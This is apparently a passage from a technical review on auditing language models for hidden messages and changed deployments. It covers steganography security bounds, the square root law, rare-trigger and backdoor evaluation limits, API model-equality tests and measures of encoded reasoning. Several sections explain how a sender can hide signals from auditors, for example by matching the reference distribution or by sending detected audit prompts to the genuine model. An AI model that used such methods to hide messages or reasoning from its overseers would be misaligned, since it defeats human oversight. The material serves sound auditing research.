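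*Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on testers that can fix any of the symbols in a sequence and sample the rest. For any distribution, on the order of the sequence length squared is enough samples, up to logarithmic factors. That is about 1,600 samples for sequences of forty choices. The number grows almost linearly with length if differences between whole sequences always show up when the tester redraws one symbol and keeps the others. The paper extends this near-linear result to mixtures of a few such distributions.

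Language models fit these assumptions imperfectly. They write from left to right, so the auditor can fix the beginning of a reply but cannot directly redraw a word in the middle while keeping what follows. With log-probabilities, the auditor can look up the probability of the complete reply with each possible word in that place, then calculate how often the system would choose each word.

### When the audited party supplies the numbers

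All these savings depend on honest answers. Canonne and Rubinfeld allow for inaccurate probabilities, but not for a party that chooses them to mislead. The audited party often runs the service that reports log-probabilities, so it could draw replies from only half of the 40-bit versions while reporting a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ for each. The auditor would then calculate an entropy of exactly 40 bits and a distance of zero from the honest system.

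The auditor can check the reported probabilities against the replies, but this requires testing a sample against a known distribution. If the auditor doesn't know the code and has no other information, the test takes millions of replies, which removes the advantage of log-probabilities.

Fixed prefixes make checking easier, because the auditor can compare the reported probability of the next word with how often the system chooses it. In the example with 39 fixed wordings, the service would report a probability of one half for a word that comes back every time. But a service that can detect such requests could send them to a model without the code and use the code only in ordinary traffic. An auditor who has the weights can calculate the model's probabilities and continue prefixes without relying on the service, but the replies under audit still have to come from the deployed system, where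 other software may be choosing among the model's outputs.

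## Theory: hidden information that more samples do not reveal

All the tests so far rely on a difference between an honest system's outputs and a dishonest one's. A sender may be able to remove that difference, keep it too small for the amount of text available, or confine it to prompts the auditor never tries. In some of these cases, even unlimited samples would not help.

### Cachin's definition of secure hiding

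Cachin (2000) treats the warden's problem as a hypothesis test in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. The warden knows the distribution of innocent messages and the distribution of messages with hidden content, but not the key that the sender and receiver share. A scheme is ε-secure if the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε bits, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. To compute the divergence, Cachin averages the log-ratio over innocent messages, whereas the earlier examples average it over the audited system's outputs.

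The definition limits every possible test, because processing data cannot increase KL divergence. Whatever the auditor computes from a reply, such as a word count or a classifier's score, the honest and dishonest versions of the result differ by at most ε. This includes the final verdict, which has only two values, so the limit applies directly to the error rates. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, then

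α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ ε.

An auditor who never accuses an honest system must therefore miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of dishonest ones, which is 99.3% for ε = 0.01. With n independent replies the limit rises to nε, so at ε = 0.01 an auditor needs at least 650 replies to get both error rates down to 1%. If ε is zero, the limit is zero for every n, and the inequality holds only when α = 1 − β, so the test flags honest and dishonest systems equally often.

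Because the auditor lacks the key, the dishonest distribution is an average over all possible keys. In the 40-bit system with a constant secret and an unknown code, any version is equally likely to be in either half, so a single reply has exactly the honest distribution and the secret is perfectly hidden. But the collision test can detect the hiding over several million replies, so an auditor should apply the definition to everything the system has written rather than to each reply separately.

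Cachin warned that the value of such a proof depends on how accurately it models innocent messages. If innocent messages were strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, but no warden would let prisoners exchange such strings.

### Outputs that match the reference exactly

When the secret in the 40-bit example varies, the hiding is perfect for any number of replies. Each version keeps its honest probability, ½ × 2⁻³⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁰. A separate coin toss sets each secret bit, so every possible sequence of 10,000 replies also keeps its honest probability while carrying 10,000 secret bits.

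Knowing the code doesn't help. The auditor can sort the replies into halves and write down the resulting bits, but an honest system's replies also produce a random-looking sequence. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of hidden information should still think so after reading a billion replies.

The match is exact only if the secret bits are as random as fair coin tosses. If 60% of them were 1, an auditor who knew the code would need about 530 replies to detect the imbalance with error rates of 1%. Encrypting the message before hiding it removes such patterns. The match also fails if the auditor can see something related to the secret, so planting the secrets makes detection possible. Otherwise the auditor needs evidence beyond the output distribution, such as the message's effect on behaviour, or has to remove the randomness that hides the message.

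### Differences that no efficient test finds

Encrypted bits differ slightly from coin tosses. Suppose the sender encrypts a message with a 128-bit key, and the auditor knows both the message and the code that sorts replies into halves. The key can take 2¹²⁸ values, so the sender could produce at most 2¹²⁸ sequences of bits. By the union bound, the probability that 160 honest replies match one of these sequences is at most 2¹²⁸/2¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 4 billion. The auditor could therefore try every key and flag the system if one fits. For this test 160 replies are plenty, but trying every key would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

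Cachin's divergence is infinite here, because an honest system can produce sequences that the sender never would. A definition that ignores limits on computation therefore misses this kind of hiding. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) uses a definition that includes those limits. It measures the gap between how often a test flags messages with hidden content and how often it flags innocent ones. A scheme's insecurity is the largest gap any test can achieve within stated limits on its running time, its program length and the number of messages it requests. The test may sample innocent messages and even choose what the sender hides.

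Security in this sense depends on pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Cryptographers widely believe that these functions exist but have not proved it. If they do, such schemes exist for language models, because the proof requires only that the sender can sample from a source whose outputs are unpredictable enough.

More replies do not solve the auditor's problem, but a flaw in the cipher or a leaked key could. An auditor who had the key in the example could compare the replies with the one sequence it predicts. About ten replies would then be enough, as when the secret is constant and the code is known.

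### The square root law

Most real hiding is imperfect, and small traces add up. For repeated messages, Cachin's definition limits the average divergence per message, but the total can still grow without limit, as *Perfectly Secure Steganography* points out. The security engineer Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that a sender would have to hide less and less per unit of text as the warden saw more of it. Under the square root law, which makes this precise, the total a sender can safely hide grows only as the square root of the amount of text.

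Filler's dissertation on hiding messages in digital images contains a simple derivation that also applies to wording. Suppose a text has n independent places where two wordings are possible, and an honest system uses the second with probability p. The sender doesn't know p. It replaces a fraction b of the choices with its own, choosing the second wording in those places with probability q.

1. At each place, the probability of the second wording changes from p to p + b(q − p). For small b, the KL divergence is about b²(q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. It grows with b² because the divergence is at its minimum when b = 0, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum.
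2. The places are independent, so the total divergence is n times as large.
3. If each replaced choice carries one bit, the payload is m = bn bits, and the total divergence is proportional to m²/n. It stays bounded only if m grows no faster than √n.

An auditor eventually catches a faster-growing payload. If q is larger than p, the auditor can count the second-choice wordings and flag the text when the count is past the midpoint between the honest average, np, and the dishonest one. Both error rates are then at most about 4p(1 − p)/(nb²(q − p)²), which shrinks to zero if m grows faster than √n.

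For example, suppose the honest system uses the second wording 30% of the time, and the sender uses it 50% of the time in places where they hide a bit. In 10,000 places, or 250 replies with forty places each, the honest system uses the second wording 3,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 46. Hiding 100 bits adds only 20 uses on average, which is hard to notice against that variation. The table compares a sender who keeps hiding one bit per hundred places with one who follows the square root law, and gives the average excess in standard deviations of the honest count.

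| Places | Bits at a constant rate | Excess | Bits under the square root law | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.44 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.4 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 44 | 10,000 | 0.44 |

The counting test has error rates of about 1.5% at 4.4 standard deviations and almost never fails at 44. At 0.44, both error rates are about 41%, which is little better than guessing, and more text at the same excess does not lower them.

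A sender can hide somewhat more information by also encoding part of the message in which places it changes. Changing 100 of 10,000 places could convey up to about 800 bits. The safe payload then grows as √n log n, so its share of the text still shrinks as the text gets longer.

Filler extended the proof to sources in which each element depends on the one before it. The dissertation also reproduces measurements on JPEG images, in which the largest payload that left a detector's error rate unchanged grew in proportion to the image size raised to the power 0.53 or 0.54. The law applies even if the auditor knows only one statistic's value in honest outputs, rather than the whole reference distribution, as long as the hiding shifts that statistic.

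### When the law does not apply

The derivation requires q to differ from p. A sender who knows p can choose q = p, which makes the divergence zero no matter how many choices the sender replaces. In the example, all 10,000 places could then carry up to 8,800 bits, which is their total entropy. The safe payload then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, note that nobody knows the exact distribution of digital photographs, so all practical schemes for hiding messages in them are imperfect. A sender with access to a language model's token probabilities does know the exact distribution of the model's text, and can hide messages in that text without being subject to the law. The law still applies to a sender who imitates human writing, and to a model that shifts its wording without knowing precisely how often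 it would otherwise choose each word.

Approximate knowledge of p also helps the sender. Suppose the sender estimates p from s honest places and then replaces every choice in n places of its own. The typical error in the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/s), so the expected total divergence is about n/(2s) nats. If s is one million and n is 10,000, that is 0.005 nats. By Cachin's bound, an auditor who allows no false alarms would miss such a sender more than 99% of the time.

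The law can also fail because the honest system fluctuates. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) studies a radio transmitter that hides its signal in noise. If the noise is steady and its strength is known, the transmitter can send only about √n bits undetected in n uses of the channel. If a jammer randomly changes the noise strength from one time slot to the next, the transmitter can send a number of bits proportional to n, even when the warden knows how the jammer behaves. Listening longer within a slot doesn't help the warden, because the noise level stays the same throughout the slot.

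An honest assistant's wording might fluctuate similarly. Suppose its 30% rate for the second wording varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The sender who hides one bit per hundred places raises the rate by only 0.2 points. If the honest rate were constant, a million places from one day would expose this sender. But the daily variation is five times as large as the effect, and each day counts as only one sample, so the auditor would need about 540 days of text for error rates of 1%.

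Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, caution against treating the square-root law as universal. They attribute the conflict between square-root and proportional payloads to disagreement about which hiding schemes are realistic. For an audit, the main issue is whether the sender knows the reference distribution at least as well as the auditor does.

### What hiding costs the sender

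A sender who can sample honest replies but cannot look up their probabilities must do extra computation to keep hidden information secret. Dedić and colleagues proved that hiding w bits in each reply takes at least about 2ʷ/5.4 samples per reply if the scheme is to be highly secure and reliable. They also gave a scheme that needs 2ʷ samples, so the bound is close to the best possible. The sender therefore needs between about 190 and 1,024 samples per reply to hide 10 bits, and between about 200 billion and 1.1 trillion to hide 40 bits.

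The proof has two parts. First, a secure sender can use only replies it has sampled, because the honest system might never give a reply the sender invented. Second, a counting argument shows that a small number of samples cannot encode most of the possible messages. If each reply has to convey w bits, only about one sampled reply in 2ʷ will encode the right bits.

This bound limits how densely a sender can hide information, but not how much it can hide in total. With the best known scheme, hiding 1,000 bits takes about 100,000 samples at 10 bits per reply, but about 2,000 at one bit per reply. An auditor who can measure a system's computation might notice the denser sender, which samples about a thousand replies for each one it sends, compared with two for the slower sender. The bound does not apply to a sender who knows the exact probabilities.

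Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that hiding a payload in a text also raises the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem states that if someone rewrites a text to carry a payload without changing its meaning, the new text's complexity is at least that of the original plus that of the payload, minus a term that grows only logarithmically with length.

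The proof does not establish this. It treats two texts as having the same meaning if some description lets a short program reproduce either one, and then assumes that the description can be recovered from the rewritten text. But a file containing both texts is such a description, so any two texts have the same meaning by this definition, and the file cannot be recovered from one text alone. A scheme that discards the original and sends only the payload would therefore count as preserving the meaning, although its output is no more complex than the payload. The 40-bit system with a varying secret is another counterexample, because its replies have the same distribution as honest ones and so are no more complex on average. A weaker claim does hold: if a short program can extract the payload from a text, the text must be at least about as complex as the payload.

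Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko tested a substitute based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote 300 short passages so that the word choice in each sentence carried three bits. Paraphrasing the results reduced the share of sentences a decoder read correctly from 95.7% to 54.8%. The encoded passages had an average perplexity score of 1.649, compared with 1.338 for their paraphrases, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

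This test can show that an average shifts for one conspicuous scheme, but not that the score detects hidden messages in individual texts. The score fell in only 63.3% of the pairs, and it varied so much between passages that the two groups overlap heavily. Shportko gives no false-alarm rate. The comparison also lacks passages that the same model rewrote without a payload, so paraphrasing itself might explain part of the drop.

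### Behaviour that rarely appears

A rare signal poses a different problem. One instance may be enough to show that it exists, but the auditor may never see one. If the signal appears in each sample with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires about 3/p samples, which is 300,000 for a signal that appears once in 100,000 replies. The auditor must also be able to recognise the signal when it appears.

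The same calculation gives an upper limit on the leak rate after a clean audit. If the audit covered 10,000 independent replies, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that writes 100 million replies a day could still leak 30,000 times daily.

That limit applies only if the deployed system receives the same mix of prompts as the audited one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates what can go wrong when the mix differs. In its model, a system behaves differently only on trigger inputs, which make up a fraction p of test inputs and a larger fraction d of inputs after deployment. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

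A passive tester draws m inputs from the test distribution and estimates the harm in deployment. For at least one of the two systems, the safe one or the one with triggers, the expected error is at least (dL/4)(1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the share of test inputs that are triggers, d is their share in deployment, and L is the harm they cause. Suppose triggers make up one test input in 100,000 but half of the inputs in deployment, and always cause harm. After 10,000 tests, any estimate of the harm rate is off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two systems.

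An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava's proof places the triggers at random among all inputs, so each new input has the same chance of hitting one however the tester chooses it. The resulting error is at least (pL/4)(1 − mp). With the same numbers, this lower bound is only about 2 in a million, because inputs in deployment also hit the triggers with probability p on average.

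Srivastava states that this construction cannot make triggers rare for an adaptive tester but common in deployment. That larger separation between testing and deployment is computational and assumes a function that is easy to reverse only for someone who holds a secret called a trapdoor. Whoever controls the deployment uses the trapdoor to make every input a trigger, while a tester without it cannot efficiently find even one. The tester must also be unable to run the function forwards, since that would be enough to construct triggers.

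Privileged information can create the same gap without a computational assumption if the tester can only ask questions. If the trigger is a random 128-bit password, a million guesses have about a 1 in 3 × 10³² chance of finding it, however fast the tester's computer is. The people who deploy the system can include the password in every prompt.

Srivastava's white-box tester reads the model's internal state with a probe that detects triggers imperfectly. Srivastava states that the tester needs (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η) samples from the test distribution and as many from deployment, where r is the allowed error in the harm estimate, η is the probability of exceeding it, and γ is the probe's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, estimating harm to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples of each kind.

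However, the paper's correction for probe errors is wrong in general. If 10% of inputs are triggers and only those cause harm, the method with this probe converges to a harm rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. The probe is also unnecessary if the tester can measure harm on deployment samples, because averaging the harm over about 740 of them gives the same accuracy. Access to deployment inputs, which passive and adaptive testers lack, therefore helps this tester more than access to the model's internals.

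### Finding a leak, bounding its rate and certifying that none exists

*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) distinguishes three conclusions that a search for leaks can support. The auditor may find a leak, put an upper limit on how many prompts leak, or certify that no permitted prompt leaks.

One example, called a witness, is enough to show a leak, and anyone can check it by rerunning the model on the same prompt with the same random draws. The witness must also be unlikely to occur by chance. An honest reply from the 40-bit system matches a planted one-bit secret half the time, so a single match proves nothing. A match with a planted 40-bit secret would be strong evidence.

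Feng and Stiller trained versions of the Qwen3 language model to remember fictitious 16-character secrets and to refuse to reveal them. For each secret they then ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, so they knew which ones caused leaks. Of 48 combinations of model and secret, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 random prompts per combination would, on average, find no leak in 41% of those 30. Most of these misses would come from 13 combinations in which at most seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor must try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

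Using earlier results to choose the next prompt found about 28% of the leaking prompts on average, compared with 6% for random choice. But it typically still missed 43% of the leaking combinations entirely. Earlier results help only after the auditor has found a first leak without them.

A sample with no leaks can put an upper bound on the number of prompts that leak. If 256 prompts drawn at random from the 4,096 produce no leak, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak. Even a low rate of leaks may not protect against an attacker who needs only one leaking prompt.

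An auditor can certify that no prompt leaks only by checking every prompt or by proving it from how the model computes its answers. Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete, so some leak-free systems have no short proof of safety that an auditor could check quickly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These results describe the worst case, and Feng and Stiller found restricted, idealised model designs for which certification is efficient.

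Even a complete check applies only to the conditions under which the auditor ran it. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one combination that had shown no leak began to leak. Their certificates also depend on a program, called the judge, that decides which outputs count as leaks. Without any search over prompts, a trusted filter can guarantee that no output flagged by the judge reaches a user, because it replaces each one with a safe output. But if the sender uses a code that the judge cannot decode, the filter lets the message through.

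## Experiments: how many samples detect a changed output distribution

Worst-case rates apply when the difference between two systems is as hard to find as possible. Most real changes to a language model are easier to detect. Researchers have measured how much easier by deliberately changing a model and recording how often a test detects the change. These tests check for any change in the output distribution. Such a change doesn't prove that the outputs contain hidden information, and hidden information that varies from reply to reply may not change the distribution at all.

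Most of the experiments concern services that run models for customers, who usually see only the output text. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by substituting a cheaper one.

### Counting matching words

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's replies with those of the published model the service claims to run.

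1. Ask both systems to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in up to 50 tokens. Collect about ten replies per prompt from each, or 250 per system.
2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and pairs across the two. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
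4. Repeat the calculation many times with two samples from the reference, to see how large the result gets by chance. Flag the service if its result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Suppose each reply is one of two words, and the honest assistant says "Sure" half the time while the audited one says it three quarters of the time. Two honest replies match with probability 0.5, two audited replies match with probability 0.625, and an honest reply matches an audited one with probability 0.5. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting twice the third gives 0.5 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125. Identical systems would give zero. Opposite biases on different prompts can't cancel out because the test compares replies only within a prompt.

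Across five models and several kinds of change, this test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a real change. Power differed widely between models, and the table shows some of these differences. The test flags an unchanged model about 5% of the time.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
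| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The watermark is the change most like a hidden signal. It nudges word choices towards a secret, shifting list of words so that the provider can later recognise its own text. With 250 replies, an auditor who knows nothing about the list detects the watermark between 43% and 100% of the time across these four models.

Gao and colleagues also tried counting only exact repeats of whole replies, as the collision test does. That test lost most of its power as replies grew longer, because a small sample of long replies may contain no repeats. But it has an advantage on some changes, such as storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. For that change, tests based on whole replies could reach full power with enough samples, while the power of the word-matching test rose only slowly.

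In summer 2024 they audited 31 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) from nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit. They accepted an endpoint if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the published weights, and 11 endpoints matched neither. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its replies looked less varied than the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

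### One request per prompt

A provider that receives the same prompt ten times may suspect an audit and send those requests to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends each of 100 prompts only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like normal traffic.

The auditor also runs the genuine model locally and generates 100 replies to each prompt. To score every reply, the auditor finds each token's rank in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of these ranks. If the service's reply scores higher than 63 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 63. For an honest service, the percentiles over all 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the auditor flags the service if they are too uneven. The audit takes 100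 requests to the service and 10,000 local replies.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that answer some requests with a different model, and averaged their test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. A test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. Their test scored 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the word-matching test with the same number of requests. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, their test did no better than random flagging. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had secretly added an instruction to ignore safety rules.

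The rank-based test was also unaffected by a harmless difference that caused false alarms in the word-matching test. One provider's software removed the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. The word-matching test, which compared characters in this experiment, flagged that provider every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it flagged the provider 21% of the time.

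The experiments did not include a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for prompts where the substitute's score would look unusual, and the substitute for the rest.

### When honest services differ from each other

Both tests assume that an honest service uses the same settings as the reference. But a provider may choose its own temperature (which controls how random the replies are), discourage repetition or add a default instruction, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats a service as honest if it runs the claimed model in any of 16 to 19 such configurations. When the two earlier tests were adapted to tolerate all of these, both had zero power with 200 requests against a provider that replaces 10% of its replies. This is consistent with the theory of tolerant testing, which predicts that real differences are harder to detect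 when a test must accept harmless ones.

The method in *API-TAIL* relies on an honest setting affecting all replies, while partial substitution affects only some. The auditor measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the average surprise matches what is expected. If too many replies are still more than three standard deviations above expectation, the auditor flags the service.

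With 200 requests, the test caught 10% substitution by the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time across four settings. With 400 requests, the lowest rate rose to 62%. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. The test almost completely missed one deployment of an earlier Qwen model. In the setting that imitates ordinary use, it never caught 10% substitution there, even with 400 requests, and it caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time with 200 requests.

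### One token and its log-probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs much less text because it uses log-probabilities. The auditor sends the letter "x", requests a single token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the service runs on different machines and processes other customers' requests at the same time. The auditor therefore takes ten readings from each period being compared, averages each token's log-probability, and measures how far the averages have moved. Shuffling the readings between the periods shows how much movement to expect by chance.

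Suppose a token's probability rises from 50% to 51%. An auditor who could only count tokens would need about 27,000 replies to detect this with error rates of 5%, even if they already knew the original probability. The token's log-probability rises by 0.02. If individual readings of the log-probability vary by about 0.01, ten readings from before the change and ten from after are usually enough to detect it.

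To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it (training it further), adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied it to five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the word-matching test became reliable only when half the weights were deleted. In 91.5% of comparisons across all versions, the log-probabilities shifted more for an altered model than for an unaltered copy. The equivalent figure was 67.0% for the word-matching test and 87.8% for a test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

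LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any of the tests. It uses fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning and makes much smaller changes to a model. In the one model where Chauvin and colleagues compared the sizes of these changes, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

The claim that this method is a thousand times cheaper is based on token use. One comparison uses about 50 tokens, compared with 49,000 for the word-matching test, and costs about 0.03 cents instead of 33 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. Both tests take ten replies per prompt from each side, so the number of requests falls only by a factor of 25, from 500 to 20. The rest of the saving comes from shorter prompts and replies.

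The method works only where a service reports log-probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace did. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, so the researchers could not confirm how many of the alarms were real.

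*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor method that works from text alone. The method searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, a model nearly always picks the likelier token, so even a tiny change can turn an even split into near certainty. Suppose a change adds 0.01 to the gap between the two tokens' scores. At the normal temperature of 1, the even split becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which takes more than 400,000 replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes 73% to 27%, and about 50 replies are enough.

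The auditor finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only tests and is about as accurate as with log-probabilities. But a model makes few random choices at such low temperatures, and a sender would usually hide a message in those choices.

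### Why a few hundred replies are enough

There are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token replies in Llama-3's vocabulary. A worst-case test would need at least the square root of that number of replies, roughly 10¹²⁸, but the word-matching test often succeeds with 250.

One reason is that the auditor has reference replies to compare against, either generated from the published weights with the exact prompts in the audit or collected earlier from the same service. Another is that quantization and ordinary fine-tuning alter weights throughout a model, so most of its predictions shift a little, including those on unrelated subjects. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on computer code and detected the change more than half the time in its continuations of Wikipedia extracts.

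The tests also combine many small shifts, so they don't need two identical replies. Zhu and colleagues calculated the required sample size under a simplified model in which a token's probability falls as a power of its rank. If the exponent changes by ε, the number of prompts needed is proportional to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on how many replies are possible.

A sender who knows which statistic the auditor uses can avoid disturbing it. The table gives an example for each test.

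| Test | Replies from the service | A constant signal it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250, about ten per prompt | A code that keeps the frequency of each word at each position |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100, one per prompt | A code that keeps the usual spread of rank scores |
| *API-TAIL* | 200, one per prompt | A code that uses only replies typical of the model |
| Chauvin and colleagues (log-probabilities) | 10 single tokens in each period | A code that starts after the first token |

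In the 40-bit example, the parity code has the property in the first row, because each wording on its own still looks random. The word-matching test would flag this system only as often as an honest one, no matter how many replies the auditor collected, but the collision test would eventually detect it. If the split followed no simple rule, the rank-based test would fail too, because each half would contain almost the same mix of rank scores as the whole.

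The log-probability test would also miss a signal added by the software that samples the reply, and any of the tests can miss a signal that appears only on prompts the auditor does not send.

### Estimating entropy from ten answers

Researchers also estimate the entropy of language-model answers, mainly to find questions on which a model is unsure and may be making things up. They usually sample only about ten answers per question, which is workable because they group the answers by meaning. Another model reads each pair of answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one outcome. The entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy, measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

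Grouping shrinks k greatly. Even an open question, such as one asking for any piece by Beethoven, has only several hundred correct answers. Ten samples can still be too few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the plug-in entropy estimate from ten answers is too low on average, as theory predicts. Their correction estimates how many groups exist, including unseen ones, then adjusts the entropy estimate.

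Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three, one and one. The plug-in estimate is 1.69 bits. Two of the ten answers are alone in their groups, so the Good–Turing method puts the missing mass at 20%. Dividing the four observed groups by the remaining 80% gives an estimated total of five. The correction scales each observed frequency to 80% and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed. This raises the estimate to 2.09 bits. If every answer is alone in its group, Good–Turing fails, and the method instead estimates the number of groups from how strongly the answers imply one another.

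McCabe and colleagues tested the correction with five models on four sets of questions. The true entropy is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 answers and their probabilities as a stand-in. The correction had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral on biomedical questions, it reduced the error from 2.04 to 0.73. The stand-in is also a plug-in estimate and may be too low, so the real shortfall could be larger.

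*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaces the Good–Turing step with another way of estimating the missing mass. The method assumes a value for the missing mass, works out the probabilities of seen and unseen outputs from it, and calculates how much mass a sample of that size should miss. The estimate is the value at which the calculated and assumed missing mass match. McCabe and Huang tested the method on 72 artificial distributions with 2 to 50 possible outputs, using samples of ten. For uniform distributions with 20 or more outputs, the typical error was 0.49 nats (0.71 bits), compared with 1.39 nats for the plug-in estimate and 0.73 nats for an established correction that uses Good–Turing.

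The advantage mostly disappeared on real answers. When McCabe and Huang used entropy to flag incorrect answers from five language models, SENECA and four older estimators performed almost identically, and all five estimators did slightly better than the plug-in estimate. Flagging incorrect answers is a weaker test of accuracy, because estimates can be wrong and still rank the questions correctly.

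Neither method would help with the 40-bit system. SENECA limits the number of unseen outputs it includes to about 32 for a sample of ten. By its formula, ten different replies give an estimate of at most about 6 bits.

The program that McCabe and colleagues used to group answers by meaning agreed with a human on 85% to 89% of pairs, so it would misjudge five to seven of the 45 pairs among ten answers. If it separates answers that mean the same thing, the entropy estimate rises.

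The larger problem for an auditor is that grouping replies by meaning discards their wording, where steganography usually hides a message. All 2⁴⁰ versions of the reply in the 40-bit example mean the same thing, so they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero whether or not the system is signalling. Semantic entropy could bound only what a sender conveys through meaning, such as which of several equally good restaurants it recommends.

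## Experiments: encoded reasoning measured by its effects

The tests in the previous section compare a system's replies with those of a known honest model. Written reasoning has no such reference, since nobody can yet tell which traces are honest. Some researchers instead ask another model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible, but this can miss a code hidden in ordinary-looking text.

Anwar and colleagues instead judge a text by how much it helps its readers. If a model's reasoning helps that model reach the right answer but does not help an equally capable reader, the reasoning contains something that reader cannot extract.

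### Who can use the text

The method compares two readers. The receiver can decode the text, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. When a model writes reasoning for its own use, it is both sender and receiver.

The auditor chooses a task with known answers, and both readers attempt it with and without the text. They must answer without first writing any reasoning. The text's usable information for a reader is how much it improves that reader's performance. Unlike mutual information, this measure counts only what the reader can extract. A note in French may contain many bits of information, but someone who reads only English can't use them.

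The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Let R₁ and R₀ be the receiver's accuracy with and without the text, and S₁ and S₀ the sentinel's. Then

gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀), and normalised gap = gap/(R₁ − R₀).

For example, if a trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the improvements are 40 and 10 points. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the receiver's improvement.

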